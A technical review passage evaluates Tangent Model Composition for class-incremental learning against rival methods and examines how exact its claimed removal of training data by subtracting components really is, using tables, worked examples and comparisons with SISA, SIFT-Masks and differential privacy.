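Porrello and colleagues compared TMC with a dozen other methods on seven class-incremental datasets. They gave every method the same network, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and tuned each method's settings on held-out training data. The table shows final accuracy for some of the methods. DER++ replays 1,000 stored images. L2P learns small sets of extra inputs, called prompts, instead of changing the network's weights, and stores no images. ITA-LoRA is one of Porrello and colleagues' own methods.

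| Dataset | Joint training | TMC | DER++ | L2P | ITA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sketches) | 86.08 | 60.01 | 60.53 | 67.17 | 77.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.74 | 78.42 | 83.02 | 87.32 | 89.96 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 87.12 | 71.72 | 76.10 | 78.95 | 85.55 |
| Caltech-256 | 93.21 | 82.30 | 86.11 | 91.22 | 92.65 |
| MIT-67 | 87.19 | 68.66 | 68.88 | 83.17 | 86.60 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 96.79 | 60.66 | 67.23 | 63.47 | 82.00 |
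| CropDiseases (infected leaves) | 99.71 | 66.56 | 98.77 | 75.18 | 95.85 |

TMC trails ITA-LoRA by 10 to 29 points. It also loses to DER++ on every dataset, though only narrowly on two. In Liu and Soatto's class-incremental tests, by contrast, DER++ with 300 stored images beat TMC only once. The losses to L2P are stronger evidence against TMC's main claim, because L2P doesn't store images either and the testers did not invent it. TMC falls furthest below joint training on the satellite and leaf images, which are very different from ImageNet's.

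Porrello and colleagues also measured forgetting, the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end. On MIT-67 it was 12.4 points for TMC and 31.5 for DER++, yet the two finished with almost the same accuracy. TMC's forgetting must therefore have been lower because its averaged model was never as accurate on the tasks as DER++ was at its best.

### How ITA keeps ordinary networks close to the pre-trained point

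Incremental Task Arithmetic (ITA), like TMC, trains one weight change per task and averages the changes, but it uses ordinary networks. Before fine-tuning on a task, it trains only the part of the final layer that handles the new classes. These weights become part of the pre-trained point, so fine-tuning starts from a model that already classifies the new images reasonably well.

ITA then fine-tunes the network by minimizing

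training loss + (α/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − wᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning, wᵢ is its pre-trained value and α sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the pre-trained model's predictions are to that weight, averaged over the tasks seen so far. The penalty keeps sensitive weights near their starting values but lets weights that barely affect the predictions move freely. This limits how much a component trained on airports changes the scores for kitchens. The LoRA version also restricts each layer's weight change to the product of two thin matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to train.

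Staying close also makes averaging the weights of ordinary networks safer, because the averaging error shrinks quickly as the weights get closer, as it did in the toy network. ITA keeps this error small, while TMC eliminates it.

The penalty is essential to ITA. Without it, scores on MIT-67 fall from 86.60% to 52.74% for ITA-LoRA and from 85.35% to 12.01% for the version of ITA that trains all the weights. ITA-LoRA without the penalty also scores below TMC on all seven datasets. Linearization therefore protects TMC substantially against interference, but in these tests a well-chosen penalty protected ITA more.

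Most of the benefit comes from the final layer, since penalizing only that layer still gives ITA-LoRA 84.86% on MIT-67. This suggests that part of TMC's deficit comes from its random final layer and lack of a penalty rather than from linearization. Porrello and colleagues did not test a tangent model with ITA's final layer and penalty, a test that would have separated the two explanations.

ITA also keeps more information about old tasks than TMC does. For each class, it stores a statistical summary of the pre-trained network's features, but no images. It then replays 256 synthetic examples per class, drawn from these summaries, when training the final layer on later tasks.

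### How much weight the re-test can bear

The testers were promoting a rival method, and they concede that a like-for-like comparison is difficult because the methods train different parts of the network. Besides changing the backbone, they trained for 5 passes over each task's data on MIT-67 and Caltech-256, where Liu and Soatto used 50. The only setting they list for TMC is a learning rate. They give no value for β, the target logit in the Rescaled Square Loss, which Liu and Soatto found important when tasks have separate classes.

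TMC also gained surprisingly little from the better network. With ten tasks, it scored 82.30% on Caltech-256, compared with 82.37% with the original ResNet-50, and 68.66% on MIT-67, compared with 64.53%. Joint training improved by almost 10 points on MIT-67. Tangent transformers can learn these datasets well when trained on all the data at once, as the results for the larger ViT-L/16 in the first section showed. The short training may have limited TMC's accuracy, or averaging may have lost the benefit of the better features.

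Better tuning might narrow the gap, but it would have to add 18 points on MIT-67 to match ITA-LoRA and 14.5 to match L2P. Results varied by about 1 point between runs.

Later work offers less direct evidence. *Modular Embedding Recomposition for Incremental Learning* (2025) compares TMC with other methods on ImageNet-R and four other class-incremental datasets, which cover cars, birds, satellite images and skin diseases. TMC scored from 39.9 to 65.0 across the five, with an average of 56.1.

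Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, kept the tangent fine-tuning but replaced the plain running average. Their method gives each weight its own coefficient, based on the size of the gradients the optimizer recorded for it, so the merged model's output is no longer an average of the components' outputs. They did not compare their method with TMC, but they did measure the effect of tangent training. On Office-31, which contains three kinds of photograph of the same office objects, tangent training raised the reported average accuracy from 92.91% to 93.79%. Nearly all the improvement came from the webcam photographs, and accuracy on the largest group, product photos from Amazon, fell slightly.

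Other methods have since moved further ahead on ImageNet-R. FACET, the best method in *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026), reached 79.98% with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, learning ten classes at a time. TMC scored 60.01% on an easier split, with twenty classes at a time.

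## Removing a component: the argument for exactness, premise by premise

If people withdraw their data after a company has trained a model on it, deleting the stored copies doesn't change the model's weights. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have personal data erased, but Kuo, Setlur and colleagues note in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) that it is unclear what this right requires of a trained model.

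Exact removal produces the model that the same training procedure would have given without the withdrawn data, while approximate removal aims only for a similar model. Some approximate methods have a proven limit on how much the two models can differ. Others have no such guarantee, and Kuo and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers recovered information that these methods had supposedly removed.

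SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), is a well-known exact method. It splits the training set into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' outputs. If someone withdraws an image, only the model for that image's shard needs retraining. SISA has to store and run every model, whereas TMC also trains the models separately but averages them into one network.

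Liu and colleagues write that tangent components can be "disgorged". *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), which Soatto wrote with Alessandro Achille, Michael Kearns and Carson Klingenberg, uses the term to mean eliminating both improperly used data and its effects on a model.

Liu and Soatto argue that TMC can remove a component exactly by subtracting it, because each component is a separate term in an average. The argument assumes that the data to be removed influenced only one component, that this component is still available, and that someone wants to remove the whole component.

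### The subtraction

In TMC's running average, component i enters with a weight of 1/i, and each later update j shrinks its share by a factor of (j − 1)/j. To remove it, Liu and Soatto subtract whatever share is left. With their equal weights, their equation 8 becomes

δ̄_T − (1/i)·(i/(i + 1))·((i + 1)/(i + 2))···((T − 1)/T)·δᵢ = δ̄_T − δᵢ/T

Neighboring factors cancel, so every component's share is 1/T, whether it came first or last.

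Suppose three components have δ = 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which average to 0.2. Subtracting the third one's share, 0.4/3, leaves 0.067. But a model built from the first two alone would have δ = 0.1. To get it, we have to multiply 0.067 by 3/2, or in general by T/(T − 1), a step that equation 8 omits.

Without the rescaling, the result is the average of 0.3, −0.1 and 0, as if the third component existed but had never been trained. Skipping the rescaling doesn't leak anything learned from the removed data, but it gives a different model from the one the procedure would have produced without that component. In the toy network w²x at x = 1, the output is 1.13 instead of 1.2. With 50 components, the correction for one removal is only 2%, but after 25 removals the unscaled δ is half as large as it should be. Storing the sum of the components and dividing by the number that remain avoids the problem.

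Subtraction on a computer also leaves tiny rounding errors. Anyone who has kept all the components can avoid these too by recomputing the average from the remaining ones.

### Data that influenced more than one component

Subtraction leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged, so removing all the components gives back the pre-trained network, including everything it learned from ImageNet. If an image was in both the pre-training set and the fine-tuning set, subtraction removes only the influence it had through fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues state the same limit for their own method.

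One person's data can also end up in several components. If a developer distributes ten photos of the same person at random over 50 shards, the photos land in about nine shards on average. The developer can avoid this by putting all of a person's photos in one shard, but has to plan for it before training.

Sequential training also violates the premise, because earlier data affects the later components. In the three-number example from the previous section, TMC-Seq produced the components (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1/2, 1). Removing the first and averaging the others gives (1, 3/4, 1/2), while training without the first task would have given (0, 1, 1/2). The first number is still 1, although only the removed task required it.

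Choices that depend on all the data also make removal inexact, though less obviously. Kuo and colleagues point out that this affects several methods for combining networks. TIES-merging, for example, takes a vote among all the components on whether each weight should go up or down. Removing one component can change the result of the vote, so subtracting its weights isn't enough.

Plain TMC avoids this kind of sharing because its new final layer starts from random numbers, not from data. But developers' decisions can reintroduce it. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate and some details of the starting weights separately for each dataset. Removing one image is unlikely to change such a choice, but strict exactness would require making the choice again without that image.

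### Keeping the component or retraining it

Liu and Soatto acknowledge that removing a component without retraining requires them to "relax memory constraints" and store every component, so supporting removal in TMC takes more memory than storing a single model.

The components need not take much storage. In their removal experiments, Liu and colleagues trained little more than the last attention block of their transformer, under 5% of the weights they would train in full fine-tuning. Fifty such components therefore take up less than 2.5 times the space of one full set of weights.

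Kuo and colleagues store only the combined model. When a deletion request arrives, they retrain the component on the withdrawn data, subtract it and discard it. The retrained component must match the original exactly, because any difference stays in the combined model. To ensure this, they fix the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples, and use deterministic GPU operations on identical hardware and software. A tangent model with a penalty on δ has only one solution, so in principle it wouldn't need a matching seed if both training runs converged fully.

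This saves storage, but the company has to keep the data until the request arrives and then train on it one last time. A continual learner that has to delete its old images after each task can't do this.

The table compares the options for 500 equal tasks, with SISA using 50 shards of ten tasks each. The storage column excludes the pre-trained weights.

| Method | Retraining to remove one task | Sets of weights stored | Cost of running the model |
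|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 499 tasks | 1 | 1 pass |
| SISA | 9 tasks | 50 | 50 passes |
| TMC with stored components | None | 500 | 1 tangent pass |
| Averaged ordinary networks, retraining on request | 1 task | 1 | 1 pass |

The savings add up over many requests. If 500 users withdraw one at a time, retraining a single model after each request requires training on about 125,000 tasks in total. By Kuo and colleagues' count, retraining only the withdrawn component requires training on 499 tasks, or 250 times fewer.

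### Deleting one image

Liu and Soatto report no removal experiment. The main evidence on tangent models comes from Liu and colleagues, who split seven datasets into random shards, trained one tangent transformer on each shard and averaged the transformers. The table shows that splitting the data lowered accuracy before they removed anything. The last column gives the result of averaging ordinary networks.

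| Dataset | Tangent, no split | Tangent, 10 shards | Tangent, 50 shards | Ordinary, 50 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| MIT-67 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 94.5 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 89.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 89.0 | 86.5 | 81.4 | 63.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 62.2 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 14.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.2 | 58.4 | 41.5 | 8.4 |
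| Average | 84.3 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 62.2 |

Smaller shards make each removal less wasteful but the components less accurate. With 50 shards, accuracy drops by 1.5 to 5 points on the four datasets closest to ImageNet and by almost 26 on cars.

Liu and colleagues then removed shards from the 50-shard model. Accuracy fell by only 4.0% after they had dropped 25 of them. Linearity explains why the first removals do little damage. Removing component i changes the logits by

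(h(x) − hᵢ(x))/(T − 1)

where h is the combined model. With 50 components, the output moves by 1/49 of the gap between the combined model and the removed one. With three components, it moves by half the gap.

However, a few dozen deletion requests can be enough to drop 25 shards. Subtraction can only remove a whole component, so withdrawing one image removes 2% of the training data. If each request concerns a random image, it takes about 34 requests to hit 25 of the 50 shards and about 225 to hit all of them, which leaves no fine-tuned component. Liu and colleagues call shard removal "not scalable" for this reason.

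Alternatively, they can retrain the affected component on the rest of its shard, as SISA does. Removal is still exact and takes up to 50 times less computation than retraining on the whole dataset, but accuracy fell by 6.2% when they deleted half of all the training images this way. That is more than the 4.0% from dropping half the shards, probably because 50 components trained on half-empty shards are weaker than 25 trained on full ones. However, retraining can handle thousands of separate deletion requests, compared with a few dozen for dropping shards.

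Liu and colleagues also compared their method with SISA when both dropped shards without retraining. Theirs was more accurate on every dataset and at every number of dropped shards, by 11.0% on average. They say little about how they trained the SISA models, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from linearization.

Splitting also hurts rare classes. Liu and colleagues cite this limitation from *No Matter How You Slice It*, Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll's study of SISA. If a class has 20 images and a developer scatters them over 50 shards, about two thirds of the shards contain none. The components from those shards learn to keep that class's logit near zero. Averaging then dilutes what the other components learned, and tangent models have no special protection against this.

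### Why removal doesn't depend on linearity

The ordinary networks in the table's last column are less accurate, but a developer could remove any of them just as exactly. Removal is exact because each component is trained separately, so subtracting its weights from the sum leaves the sum of the others. This holds for any kind of network.

For example, take ordinary versions of the toy network with weights 1.3, 0.9 and 1.4, which average to 1.2. Removing the third and rescaling gives 1.1, exactly the average of the first two. Linearity matters only for predicting the new output from the existing ones. From the combined tangent output of 1.4 and the third component's output of 1.8, we can calculate the new output as (3·1.4 − 1.8)/2 = 1.2, which is correct. The same calculation for the ordinary networks gives 1.18, but the true output is 1.21.

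Kuo and colleagues use ordinary fine-tuning throughout, on language models with 700 million to 1.5 billion weights. They have trouble with accuracy rather than exactness. When they trained one component for each of 200 fictitious authors, a plain average of the components gave the correct answers to questions about those authors a probability of only 0.09.

Their remedy, SIFT-Masks, raised this to 0.94. Before any training, it assigns each weight a random direction, up or down. During fine-tuning, it resets to zero any weight change that goes against the assigned direction. For each task, it stores a mask recording which weights moved and applies that mask to the combined weight change when answering questions from the task. Since the directions are random, the mask contains no information from other tasks, and removal stays exact. A mask takes one bit per weight instead of 32, so 500 masks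 need about as much space as 16 models. SIFT-Masks also has to be given the task each question belongs to, which makes this an easier problem than the class-incremental one.

### Removing data and removing an ability

Porrello and colleagues tested removal differently. After training on a sequence of tasks, they subtracted one task's weight change from the combined model and measured accuracy on that task and on the others. They repeated this for every task. The table shows the average results for TMC.

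| Dataset | All tasks, before removal | Removed task, afterwards | Other tasks, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 60.01 | 45.77 | 54.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.42 | 55.63 | 71.83 |
| CUB-200 | 71.72 | 67.91 | 53.22 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.30 | 64.52 | 73.33 |
| MIT-67 | 68.66 | 29.77 | 62.03 |
| RESISC45 | 60.66 | 6.64 | 52.31 |
| CropDiseases | 66.56 | 6.24 | 53.21 |

On ImageNet-R, the model still classified 45.77% of the removed task's images correctly. ITA-LoRA's accuracy on the removed task fell much further, from 77.79% to 22.77%, but its accuracy on the other tasks also fell by 25 points.

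These numbers don't look like the result of exact removal. Each task has its own classes, so a model with a random final layer that had never trained on a task should score close to zero on it. Pre-training might have taught the network to recognize the objects, but not which of the new outputs stands for which object. The most likely explanation is that the model still had a final layer trained on the removed task.

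ITA certainly keeps such a layer, because the layer is part of its pre-trained point, which subtraction doesn't change. The paper's appendices give conflicting evidence about whether TMC had one. They list only two differences between TMC and ITA, the linearization and the missing penalty, which implies that TMC had a trained final layer too. But they give settings for training that layer only for the testers' own methods. If TMC did have a trained final layer, a random one can't explain its low scores in the previous section.

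The damage to the other tasks is also suspicious. Kuo and colleagues found that accuracy on the remaining tasks rose as they removed more components, because fewer were left to interfere with each other. Porrello and colleagues don't say how they scaled the subtraction, and subtracting all of δᵢ instead of δᵢ/T could have caused such damage.

Even a flawless version of this test would measure whether the model had lost an ability, not whether it had lost the data. If 50 shards all contain images of kitchens, a model can lose one shard exactly and still recognize kitchens because of the other 49. A model can also score badly on a task while its weights still carry information from the task's data. To check exact removal, we would have to compare the model with one trained without the data. TMC doesn't guarantee that removing a component will remove an ability, because other components or the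 pre-training may supply the same ability.

### Approximate removal and privacy

Many models have no separate components to subtract. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) studies a single network that learns one task after another, starting each time from the previous weights. Because an early task influences everything that follows, the paper uses approximate removal with a proven guarantee. For any set of possible models, the probability that removal produces one of them is at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus a small allowance, and the same bound holds with removal and retraining swapped. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

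Hu and colleagues' simplest method adds enough random noise to the trained weights to hide the largest possible difference from a retrained model. It needs almost no storage, but it can greatly reduce accuracy when someone withdraws a recent task, because later training has not yet diluted that task's influence. A second method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the retrained weights. It loses less accuracy but needs more storage, so they also combine the two. These methods, like Golatkar and colleagues' Mixed-Privacy Forgetting, lose accuracy when they process a removal request, whereas TMC loses it in advance by splitting the data.

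Exact removal makes the new model independent of the withdrawn data, but privacy risks remain. Copies of the old model may still exist, and comparing the model before and after removal can expose the withdrawn data.

Differential privacy addresses that risk by capping each image's influence on every training step and adding noise, which limits how much any single image can affect the model. Liu and colleagues applied it to the last attention block. Again, a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. On the CUB-200 birds dataset, the tangent model reached 82.2% accuracy at ε = 8 and 46.3% at ε = 1, compared with 77.2% and 11.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. But training only the final layer gave 82.1% and 44.9%, so linearizing the rest of the block added very little. On cars, a harder dataset for tangent models, accuracy fell from 67.2% without privacy to 26.8% at ε = 8.
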